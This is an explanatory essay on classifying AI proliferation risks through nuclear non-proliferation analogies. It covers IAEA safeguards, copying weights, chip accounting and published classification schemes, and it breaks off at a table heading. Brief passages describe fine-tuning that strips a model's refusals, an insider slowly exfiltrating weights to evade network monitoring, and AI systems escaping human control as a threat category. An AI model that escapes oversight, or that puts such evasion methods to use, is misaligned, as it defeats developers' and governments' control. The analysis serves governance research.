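# Classifying proliferation risks from advanced AI: secret programmes, developers outside agreements, published weights and non-state access

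## What does proliferation mean, and what can spread in the case of AI?

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to holders who did not have it before. Most people know the word from nuclear weapons, and much of the vocabulary that researchers and officials now use for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) comes from nuclear policy. The term applies whatever the new holder intends. It covers a state that builds a nuclear bomb only to deter a neighbour. It also covers a hospital that downloads a powerful AI model to read scans, because the hospital acquires any capabilities in the model that a criminal could use.

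Nuclear specialists distinguish horizontal proliferation, in which countries without nuclear weapons obtain them, from vertical proliferation, in which countries that already have them get more or better ones. The Federation of American Scientists' reference page *Nuclear Nonproliferation* ties vertical proliferation to improvements in quality, though in wider use the term also covers increases in number. In *The Other Proliferation*, published by Project Syndicate in August 2024, the American diplomat Richard Haass argued that vertical proliferation, above all by China but also by Russia and the United States, is perhaps the more dangerous of the two today. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*,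 credit a robust system of treaties and monitoring for keeping that number low.

AI proliferation can be vertical or horizontal. A company that trains a stronger successor to its own model adds to vertical proliferation, while a rival that catches up or an outsider who copies the model file adds to horizontal proliferation. *AI governance challenges part 3*, an article from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, defines proliferation more narrowly as the rapid spread of cutting-edge models through free access, leaks or theft, leading to misuse. This definition covers only spread that leads to misuse, and it leaves out developers who reach the same capability alone and in secret, a route that has caused some of the worst problems for nuclear inspectors.

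### The categories that nuclear practice produced

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon State as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon State, so a country that tested its first bomb after that date can join only in that category. Non-nuclear-weapon States promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. Nuclear-weapon States promise not to transfer them to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon State make them. Article IV leaves all parties free to use nuclear energy peacefully. Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon States to accept nuclear safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that no material in peaceful use goes into weapons.

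Japan is the standard example of a declared programme under inspection. It has a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. Such plants separate plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, from spent reactor fuel. In *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, Shimizu (2026) described the laboratory that Japan and the IAEA run jointly on the site and reported that the agency has drawn its "broader conclusion" for Japan every year since 2004. This is the IAEA's strongest finding. It means that declared material has stayed in peaceful use and that the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities in the country. Reaching it takes years. In 2026 the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, counted 75 states with a broader conclusion and another 63 still being evaluated.

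A government can use an inspected nuclear programme to keep open the option of building a bomb. Allison and Herzog use the political scientist Vipin Narang's term "hedging" for building up advanced nuclear skills under the legal cover of a civilian programme while putting off the decision about weapons. They contrast it with "hiding", which means pursuing the bomb in secret, and "sprinting", which means racing for it openly. A state may move from one strategy to another as its fear of detection rises or falls.

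Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a country's nuclear material, and the IAEA inspected its declared facilities every year. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA teams working with a UN special commission revealed an extensive covert weapons programme that the annual inspections had left "virtually undetected", according to a briefing for the US Congress (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017). The *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* reports that some of the secret work took place at inspected facilities, in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. It blames the safeguards system more than the way the IAEA ran it. Routine access generally stopped at agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities, as an IAEA booklet of 2002 explains, so inspectors could do their job correctly and still miss secret work in a neighbouring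 building.

The remedy adopted after the discovery in Iraq was the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997. IAEA's *Additional Protocol* explains that the agency could adopt some new methods, such as environmental sampling and satellite imagery, under its existing authority, but needed new consent from each state for information about, and access to, every part of the fuel cycle from mines to waste. States conclude the protocol voluntarily. In June 2026, Shimizu put the number of states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol at 140, and repeated the warning that without a protocol the IAEA cannot credibly say that a country has no undeclared programme.

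India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they do not violate it by holding nuclear weapons. They are still subject to some inspection. IAEA (2023) reported on three states, including India, with an older type of agreement that covers only the facilities and material it lists. The agency found that the listed items remained in peaceful use in 2022, but this finding does not cover anything unlisted.

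North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later announced that it was leaving. The head of the IAEA described the events in early 2003 in the agency's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. Since 1993 the IAEA had been unable to verify that North Korea had declared all its nuclear material. In December 2002 the country cut the agency's seals, obstructed its cameras and ordered its inspectors out, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Article X permits withdrawal but requires three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council. North Korea argued, in Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, that it had only suspended an earlier withdrawal in June 1993 and could put it into effect at once, which also released it from its safeguards agreement. The IAEA held that the agreement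 remained in force. North Korea could therefore be classified as either a state outside the system or a member in breach of it, and the two call for different responses.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist, ran an international network that sold nuclear technology to governments. Iran Watch's copy of *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities*, a US sanctions notice, lists centrifuge parts, designs and some complete centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) supplied to Iran and Libya, and weapon designs supplied to Libya. The United States believed that North Korea was also a customer, and according to Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade*, some customers remained unidentified. Buyers could skip the slow early stages of a nuclear programme. Part of what the network sold was information, and the Los Angeles Times (2008) reported an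 IAEA finding that sellers were putting most of the sensitive documents into electronic form, which could be e-mailed or carried on a memory stick. Such files are harder to eliminate than centrifuges because nobody can be sure how many copies exist.

Private dealers and terrorist groups cannot sign a treaty between states. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) therefore places duties on every state, whether or not it has joined the NPT. States must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors from making, acquiring or possessing these weapons, and they must account for related materials, guard them and control their export. One reason for the special attention to non-state actors, according to FAS, is that deterrence fails against a terrorist group because it has no territory to threaten with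 retaliation. The resolution defines a non-state actor broadly, as any person or entity that acts without a state's lawful authority in the matter. Applied literally to AI, this definition would cover nearly the whole industry, because private companies build most of the leading models. It is clearer to keep the term for groups such as criminal gangs and terrorists, and to call the companies developers.

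Nuclear proliferation can also be reversed. South Africa abandoned its weapons programme, dismantled its bombs and joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon State on 10 July 1991, and the IAEA verified the dismantling. Inspectors can verify such steps because a bomb needs fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. Allison and Herzog note that producing this material takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions, whereas a small laboratory may be enough to assemble the weapon. Monitoring has therefore concentrated on the material.

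### How developers make and run a model

An advanced AI model has several ingredients, which behave very differently once they are outside the developer's control. The model begins as a huge set of numbers with no useful content. During training, specialised chips run text, images or other data through it and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. The finished numbers are the model's weights. Together with the code to run them, they make a working model that fits in ordinary computer files.

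Compute is the chips and running time used to train a model. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives about 2×10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and 2×10²⁵ for GPT-4, both from the American company OpenAI. This ten-thousandfold increase within one developer is one of the clearest examples of vertical proliferation in AI. Belfield adds that the largest training runs last months and use a large share of a company's computing power.

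Running a finished model takes far fewer resources than training it. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can put questions to the model and can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. Fine-tuning can add abilities and remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model as a safeguard against harmful requests. Most users have only hosted access, in which they send requests through a website or programming interface and receive answers from a model running on the provider's machines, without access to the weights.

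### Five things that can spread

"The spread of AI" may refer to the spread of chips, weights, training know-how, a model's outputs or hosted access. A government that wants to limit the spread needs to know whether anyone can count each of these, copy it or take it back.

| | Count | Copy | Take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Only by manufacturing more | Yes, by seizure |
| Weights | Only while they stay on known machines | Yes, exactly and at almost no cost | No, once copies are outside |
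| Training know-how | No | Written parts easily, practical skill slowly | No |
| Outputs | The provider can log what it sends | Yes | No |
| Hosted access | Yes, by account and by request | No, though users can share an account | Yes, for future requests |

Of the things that can spread in AI, chips are the most like fissile material. Belfield argues that they are detectable, countable and made by few companies, and that their production is even more concentrated than that of controlled nuclear goods. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies. His argument assumes, as he acknowledges, that the best models will continue to need the most compute. Better algorithms, or methods that divide a training run among many scattered sites, would weaken the argument.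 The Centre for Future Generations makes a similar point about rules that rely on compute thresholds, since developers may need less compute over time to reach the same capability. Knowing who has chips also doesn't fully establish who uses them, because customers abroad can rent time on them without importing any.

A developer can lose control of a model's weights within a week of sharing them. The American company Meta launched its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and allowed researchers to apply for the weights. Within a week, according to the Centre for Future Generations, several users had posted them on multiple websites in breach of Meta's terms. Until then, Meta could in principle list everyone who had a copy. After the leak it could not, because anyone who downloads the files can store them offline and pass them on unseen. Meta could still object to how people used the model,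 but it could not recall the copies.

Training know-how is knowing how to turn chips and data into a good model, including which data to choose, how to set up the run and how to notice when it is going wrong. Some of it is in papers and code. The rest is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing the work and that manuals convey badly. How much the need for tacit knowledge limits proliferation is disputed even for nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog cite Montgomery's argument that states struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, but reply that general-purpose AI is now so common that most states are likely to have people who can use it. Training a leading model is harder than using AI, however, and a lack of tacit knowledge probably still slows newcomers who try to do it.

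Outputs are the text, code or pictures that a model returns. In 2019 the American chip company NVIDIA published StyleGAN, a generator of realistic images. A website showed its invented faces to any visitor, and fake social media accounts with such faces turned up later that year. The people behind those accounts needed only the pictures, not the model. An output can also be dangerous information. Allison and Herzog warn that language models may guide less experienced staff through the steps of building a weapon. Outputs can also be used to train another model, which is known as distillation.

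Hosted access leaves the provider with the most control. The provider can see each request, refuse it, limit how many a user sends and close the account. However, the user keeps any answers received before the account was closed.

A small project from March 2023 combined several of the five. Stanford researchers made a model called Alpaca for under $600 by fine-tuning the weights of Meta's LLaMA on text that OpenAI's model had produced. The project used so little compute that counting chips would not have detected it. The researchers later took Alpaca offline because of safety concerns, but the Centre for Future Generations notes that the instructions for rebuilding it stayed on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

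Few organisations have held the most capable models. In September 2024 Belfield thought that international rules could concentrate on five to ten very large companies, and he named four models that he expected governments to test next: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Meta's Llama 4. Meta published the weights of its leading models for anyone to download, which made Llama an "open-weight" model. The other three companies kept theirs private. By October 2026 newer generations had replaced all four models.

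## How does copying a model differ from diverting bomb material?

Nuclear safeguards depend on the fact that diverting plutonium from a plant reduces the amount left there. Careful bookkeeping can in principle expose that loss. Copying a model's weights leaves the original files in place, so a check of the owner's inventory would find nothing missing.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

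Inspectors first need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% of the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium below 20%, which needs further enrichment before it is suitable for a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

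The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kg, includes an allowance for losses during conversion and manufacture. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, therefore says that people are mistaken when they treat it, as they often do, as the minimum needed to build a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* restates an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the IAEA's values for directly usable material are not technically defensible. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and member states would have to pay for the extra inspections. That expense is probably part of the reason the IAEA has kept the 8 kg threshold.

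The next step is the material balance. An operator measures everything in a defined part of the plant, waits for a set period (often a year), measures again, and compares the result with the books:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the measured stock at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the measured stock at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose a store begins with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should then hold 110 kg, so if the operator measures 107 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

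Where the material comes in countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Plants that handle powders and solutions almost never reach zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the equipment. The IAEA expects the uncertainty in a material balance to be 0.2% at an enrichment plant, 1% at a plant that separates plutonium and 25% at a separate waste store.

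Inspectors also want to discover a diversion before anyone can turn the material into a weapon. The glossary estimates that a well-prepared state could make finished bomb components from plutonium metal in seven to ten days, from plutonium oxide in one to three weeks, from spent fuel in one to three months, and from low-enriched uranium in three to twelve months. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the matching goals for detection: one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same material inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Even if inspectors met the one-month goal, a state that diverted plutonium metal could already have finished the components. An older edition of the glossary, on the website of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, defined detection time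 as the maximum that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. The 2022 edition defines it as an estimate of the time available.

### What measurement error can hide

If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an uncertainty of 1%, one standard deviation of the yearly balance is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Nobody could tell from an 80 kg shortfall alone whether anything was wrong, because measurement error would produce one at least that large about one year in six.

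Inspectors who want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm must set the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, which is 132 kg here. They would have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion only if it reached 3.29 standard deviations, a further 1.645 above the threshold. That is about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. A diversion of only 8 kg would trigger the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing had been taken.

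Lyman reports a very similar calculation for Rokkasho, a Japanese reprocessing plant that was still in start-up testing when he wrote. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the smallest loss yearly accounting could reliably detect there was 246 kg. The IAEA once used the same formula to set a relaxed goal for such plants and later dropped it. Some saw the change as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suggests it may have concealed how poorly the method performed. His paper is two decades old, but the 2022 glossary still gives the 1% uncertainty behind Miller's estimate as the expected value.

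A discrepancy of this size occurred at a Japanese fuel plant in Tokai-mura, where plutonium powder clung to the inside of the sealed boxes in which staff handled it. By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator's instrument for measuring the residue had an uncertainty of about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out that at least one significant quantity was missing. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator refused until an American pressure group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement, and in November 1996 announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

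Accounting performed better at the British plant Thorp, where a broken pipe leaked a solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium over several months. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the plant's safeguards department was the first to notice a problem, in March 2005, when the amount measured on arrival did not match the amount shipped. The warning came eight months late, but accounting could still detect the leak because a physical loss leaves a discrepancy.

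Inspectors have never relied on accounting alone. They also use seals, cameras and environmental samples, and check that a plant's layout matches its declared design. The IAEA's list of ways to defeat inspections includes falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have left. All of these are attempts to hide missing material.

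### A copy leaves the inventory unchanged

Copying a model, unlike diverting bomb material, leaves no shortfall to conceal. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up 2.4 terabytes at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could transfer it in 32 minutes. A material balance would show one set of weights at the beginning and one at the end. Even an auditor who compared the files bit by bit would learn only that the original is intact.

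The developer can still try to catch the copying while it happens, since 2.4 terabytes of outgoing traffic in half an hour ought to attract attention. A patient insider could spread the transfer over 60 days at less than 4 megabits a second, about as much as one video stream. Nuclear inspectors call the same tactic protracted diversion, the removal of a significant quantity in many small amounts, but they may detect the loss when they next measure the stock. If nobody spots the traffic or keeps the network logs, inspecting the weight files later will not reveal that they were copied.

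A significant quantity is also hard to define for weights. Eight kilograms of plutonium might make one bomb, and a second bomb needs roughly as much again. Part of a set of weights is close to useless, but a complete set can be copied any number of times.

The goal of timely detection also makes little sense for a copied model, because a recipient with suitable chips needs only to load the files. The equivalent of conversion time could be less than a day. It would also be hard to know when to stop looking for copies. The IAEA can stop tracking nuclear material once a state has consumed it or diluted it beyond practical recovery, but deleting a file from one machine does not show whether copies remain on others.

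### Running the copy takes chips

To run the model, someone must load its weights into the memory of suitable chips. The 2.4 terabytes of weights need 18 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Storing each parameter in 4 bits halves the files and reduces the number of chips to 9, but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. These are minimums, because the chips must also hold the working data for every conversation in progress.

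Economists call a good "rival" when one person's use of it leaves less for others. Chips are rival in this sense, unlike model weights. A chip running one job is unavailable for another, and a smuggler who delivers a chip to one buyer cannot deliver it to a second. Chips are also separate objects with serial numbers, so an inspector could treat a data centre like a store of fuel assemblies, where the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero. This makes chips easier to account for than plutonium in solution.

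However, counting chips does not reveal what they are doing. Nuclear inspectors face an equivalent problem. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, "misuse" includes undeclared production at a declared plant. The IAEA's example is a state that puts undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor, where some of it turns into plutonium, and then removes it. An operator could likewise train or run an undeclared model in an inspected data centre without moving any chips. An inspector would therefore need some evidence of what the chips were used for, as well as a count of them.

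How many missing chips matter also depends on what a government wants to prevent. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that an inspector looking for secret training could safely ignore one missing crate of chips. The same crate would matter to an inspector trying to stop anyone from running a stolen copy, because 9 to 18 chips would be enough to run one. A group with 18 chips could run one copy, but it would need 18,000 to run a thousand at once. Chip controls can therefore limit how much a holder uses a model more easily than they can prevent its use altogether.

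### Hosted access has no nuclear equivalent

The closest equivalent to hosted access in nuclear energy is buying electricity from a neighbour's reactor, which gives the buyer the benefit without having access to the fuel. But the buyer learns nothing about making a bomb from the electricity, whereas a model's answers may contain dangerous knowledge. Nuclear practice therefore offers little guidance on hosted access.

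Pan and Cheng (2025) write in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that when people run models on their own hardware instead of through a provider, a government or developer loses the chance to detect misuse, enforce limits on answers and verify what the model is for. Writing after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a capable open-weight model, they concluded that advanced models no longer depend on a connection to a large data centre. That is true of models small enough to run on local machines. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters still needs a rack of expensive chips, although a company or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent one.

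A provider cannot take back answers it has already given, but it has an exact record of them, whereas accountants at a plutonium plant have no exact record of what left. Even so, the record may not make a customer's project obvious, because the customer may spread it over several accounts or ask questions that look harmless one at a time.

| | Bomb material | Weights | Chips | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
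| What the original holder loses | The material | Nothing | The chips | Some running time |
| Trace in the records | A shortfall, which measurement error may hide | None in the inventory; perhaps some in network logs | A missing item | A log of requests and answers |
| Time from receipt to use | Days to a year, depending on the form | Loading time, given suitable chips | Installation time, plus months to train a leading model | None |

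### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Several AI company leaders and officials have compared AI to nuclear technology. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) noted that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested an equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works rely on three similarities: both technologies have civilian and military uses, both might harm whole societies, and great powers compete over both.

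Hatz's defence of the analogy holds even if the two technologies are not much alike. She argues that nuclear history gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry between states, failures to learn from, and precedents for proposals that would otherwise seem too radical to discuss. On her account, finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. This modest claim is difficult to refute, since a poor fit supports it as much as a good one. It is a better argument for studying nuclear history than for any particular institution. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, similarly argues that people who want to verify limits on AI can learn from nuclear verification and should start the technical work now, even if a political agreement looks unlikely.

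Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think the nuclear comparison does harm. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every sector, most of them commercial, while the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb. They also find nothing in AI equivalent to plutonium, and they describe the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. In their view, even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

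Nuclear accounting can use a significant quantity as a threshold because a state either has enough plutonium for a bomb or does not. No amount of computing power or test score marks a comparable boundary for AI, so any threshold in a law or treaty would be a convention. But the nuclear threshold is partly a convention too, as the dispute over whether to set it at 4 kg or 8 kg shows, which weakens the objection to AI thresholds.

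A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026 also points out that states designed and built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while AI comes mainly from companies that have commercial motives and move faster than governments can regulate. Minval published the essay in Russian, and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarised it in Romanian. It argues that admirers of the nuclear order give its institutions too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to have the bomb and built it. If that history is right, copying the IAEA would not recreate the conditions that made many governments hold back.

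Private ownership may make control easier in some respects, because a government can license, inspect and fine a company on its own territory, which it cannot do to a foreign state. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than creating international frameworks and should come first. Pan and Cheng propose a global tax on models, based on how much each could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The tax would give developers an incentive to build in safety features or restrict access to their most dangerous models. It would also require measuring those risks, which Pan and Cheng concede may be impossible to do precisely.

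The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can trace copies of a model. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, accepts that AI resembles nuclear technology in its possible consequences, but notes that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply once their weights are available. He doubts that treaties can move fast enough. Gibbons (2026), in the War on the Rocks article *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes two other experts who see no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful model that anyone can use and improve.

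Defenders of the analogy mostly concede this point and propose controlling chips instead. A former American nuclear war planner writes in Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026) that "AI has no plutonium" and that weights can be copied. The column therefore proposes treaties covering things that outsiders can observe, such as computing power and military deployment, along with export controls on the most advanced chips and training clusters. Hatz describes a more developed version, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which participating states would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stay out.

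Horowitz and Kahn doubt that chips can take the place of plutonium. They point to reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced NVIDIA chips into China, and they expect Chinese companies to eventually make what a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make now. More efficient methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. If openly available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, buyers have less reason to want the best chips.

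Smuggling is the weakest of these arguments. It shows that chip accounting misses some chips, but plutonium accounting at a large plant could miss enough material for dozens of bombs, and governments still found it worth having alongside seals and cameras. Efficiency and open models are more serious because they reduce what even perfect accounting could achieve. Chip controls are most useful if dangerous capabilities continue to require very large training runs or thousands of copies running at once. If a single copy on a dozen chips is enough to do great harm, the controls will do little once others have the weights. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls delay competitors, but object that governments may mistake this delay for a permanent barrier.

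Chip accounting also needs the consent of the states that have the chips, and commentators draw conflicting lessons from nuclear history about such agreements. Soon after the Second World War, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Townhall's columnist blames the plan's failure on the first mover's refusal to give up its superiority in exchange for a promise, and warns against asking the United States to freeze AI development while China continues. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until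 the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

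## How should the kinds of spread be classified?

A classification of proliferation should help officials decide how to respond when they learn that a dangerous capability has reached a new holder. Its categories should be based on facts that can be observed at the time, such as whether a model's weights are on a public website. The holder's intentions are a less useful basis because they may become known only years later, or never. Each category should also call for a different response, since there is little reason to separate kinds of spread that call for the same one.

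Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, takes more formal tests from a 2013 method by Nickerson and colleagues for building taxonomies. The categories should not overlap, and together they should cover every case. They should also be few enough to use, open to additions, and help explain the things they sort. Most published schemes for AI proliferation fail at least one of these tests, usually because their categories overlap.

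### What the published schemes sort by

The Centre for Future Generations has the simplest scheme. It separates models the developer released freely from models somebody leaked or stole. People can usually establish whether the developer consented, and each category has its own remedy. For free release, the Centre suggests restricting the publication of high-risk models or releasing them in stages. For leaks and theft, it suggests compulsory security standards with audits. The scheme doesn't cover people who misuse a hosted model without obtaining its weights.

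Cottier (2022), in *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, divides the spread more finely. He calls the spread of existing AI products "diffusion" and sorts it by mechanism, the final means by which a new holder acquires something that another already had. If a company buys chips and builds a replica of a rival's model, the mechanism is replication, and the chips only made it possible. The introduction to his series, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, lists open publication, replication, theft and leaks among the mechanisms. Cottier treats independent discovery separately, because blocking a transfer achieves little if the recipient was about to reach the same result alone.

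Sorting by mechanism can show when the main route changes. Another post in the series, *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, covers models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3, which Cottier defines as needing at least 10²³ FLOP to train. Until May 2022, organisations mostly obtained the weights of such a model through their own incremental research. After the release of OPT-175B that month, the main route was for one organisation to replicate GPT-3 and publish the result. A government watching only the organisations able to pay for a large training run would have missed this change.

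What has passed from one holder to another also matters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats the spread of models separately from the spread of algorithms and data. The distinction is useful because a gang would need thousands of chips to get much from a stolen training method, but might need only a rack of them to run stolen weights.

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, sorts by the reasons why governments might lose control. At the time, most proposals relied on tracking the large amounts of compute behind leading models. Kembery describes five developments that could defeat this approach, whose initials give the list its name, SHADOW:

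- Small models need too little compute to reach a legal threshold.
- Hidden models escape the attention of regulators.
- Augmented models gain abilities after training, through better prompting or fine-tuning.
- Decentralised processes use chips at many scattered sites.
- Open-weight models are available for anyone to download.

These developments often occur together. Kembery's example is GPT4chan, which somebody made by fine-tuning an open-weight model on racist hate speech. People downloaded it nearly 1,500 times before it was removed. It was both augmented and open-weight, and an official could not tell from its place on the list whether to worry about the original release, the fine-tuning or the website that hosted the result. SHADOW works better as a checklist of weaknesses in compute-based rules than as a set of categories, and Kembery presents it only as a way to begin a conversation.

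The "hidden" heading is the hardest to use because Kembery divides it into models below, above and outside the reporting rules. Developers have no duty to report a model below the threshold. The developer of a model above the threshold broke the rules by failing to report it properly. A model outside the rules comes from another jurisdiction, and users may reach it through a VPN, a service that disguises their location. The remedies are, respectively, to change the threshold, enforce the law and negotiate with a foreign government.

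These labels can also change while the model stays the same. Kembery had in mind the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, set under a 2023 executive order. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). A developer that had failed to report a model above the threshold would have been in breach of the order until then, but would have had no duty under it afterwards.

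*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) instead starts with who or what might do harm, and names three threats: rival states, "rogue actors" and AI systems that escape human control. It proposes restraining rival superpowers through deterrence, since each would expect the others to sabotage any project that threatened to dominate them. Rogue actors are less predictable, so the paper proposes limiting their capabilities rather than relying on threats to change their intentions. This means tracking chips, protecting weights and research from theft, and building safeguards into publicly available models.

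Hendrycks and colleagues count small pariah states as rogue actors, along with terrorist groups. They therefore group actors by whether threats are likely to work on them, rather than by whether they are legally states. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to deter an actor or deny it the means. But governments will disagree about which states are pariahs, and inspections cannot settle the disagreement.

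The legal line between state and non-state activity is also unclear. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection from a security dialogue between American and Chinese experts, argues that the two overlap. Models, data, skilled people and cloud services cross borders, and private companies are often subject to state regulation while serving users with no connection to a state.

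Zhang avoids the question of legal status by describing possible attackers through six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five tiers. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million and are based on what real attackers spent, including about $900,000 in today's money for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two attackers who might both be called "moderately capable" can differ considerably on these attributes. A radicalised microbiology graduate working alone has knowledge and time but little money, and might want help with planning, while a five-person criminal gang with money and rented servers might need knowledge of the field.

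The scheme helps a developer decide what to test before releasing a model. It is less useful for classifying an event that has already begun, because few people would know the attacker's budget or schedule. Its 29 tiers combine into 12,500 possible profiles, although Zhang considers it concise because it has only six attributes.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that most of this debate focuses on the wrong capability. They are less concerned with hypothetical help in building biological or nuclear weapons than with surveillance and the selection of military targets, for which armed forces already use AI. They see the personal data on which companies train commercial models as part of what spreads, and they propose removing it and keeping military systems separate from those models. They also call the debate about publishing weights futile, because an adversary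 can train an imitation on a hosted model's answers. That goes too far, because an imitation may be less capable than the original model, which anyone with stolen or published weights would have. But they are right that a classification confined to weights would miss an important route.

### Three questions in one list

Discussions of AI proliferation often use a four-part list: secret programmes, developers outside agreements, open weights and non-state actors. Each is a real concern, but the list mixes three different things. The first two items are about who develops a capability. Open weights are one way the capability can spread, and non-state actors are one group that may end up using it.

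Suppose a company in a state that has not joined an AI agreement trains a capable model and publishes the weights, and a criminal gang downloads them. The event belongs under three of the four headings: developers outside agreements, published weights and non-state access. If the company also hid the training run from its own government, the event belongs under secret programmes too. A count of incidents by heading would include this event several times, but filing it under only one heading would lose most of the information.

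The loss matters because each answer suggests a different time to act. Other governments might have limited the company's supply of chips before training. Its own government might have stopped the release. After the download, only the police and the gang's intended victims could still do much, for example by arresting members or fixing the software the gang planned to attack. An official who files the case under "non-state actors" will probably think of the police first, although acting earlier might have prevented many such cases at once.

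### A table of routes

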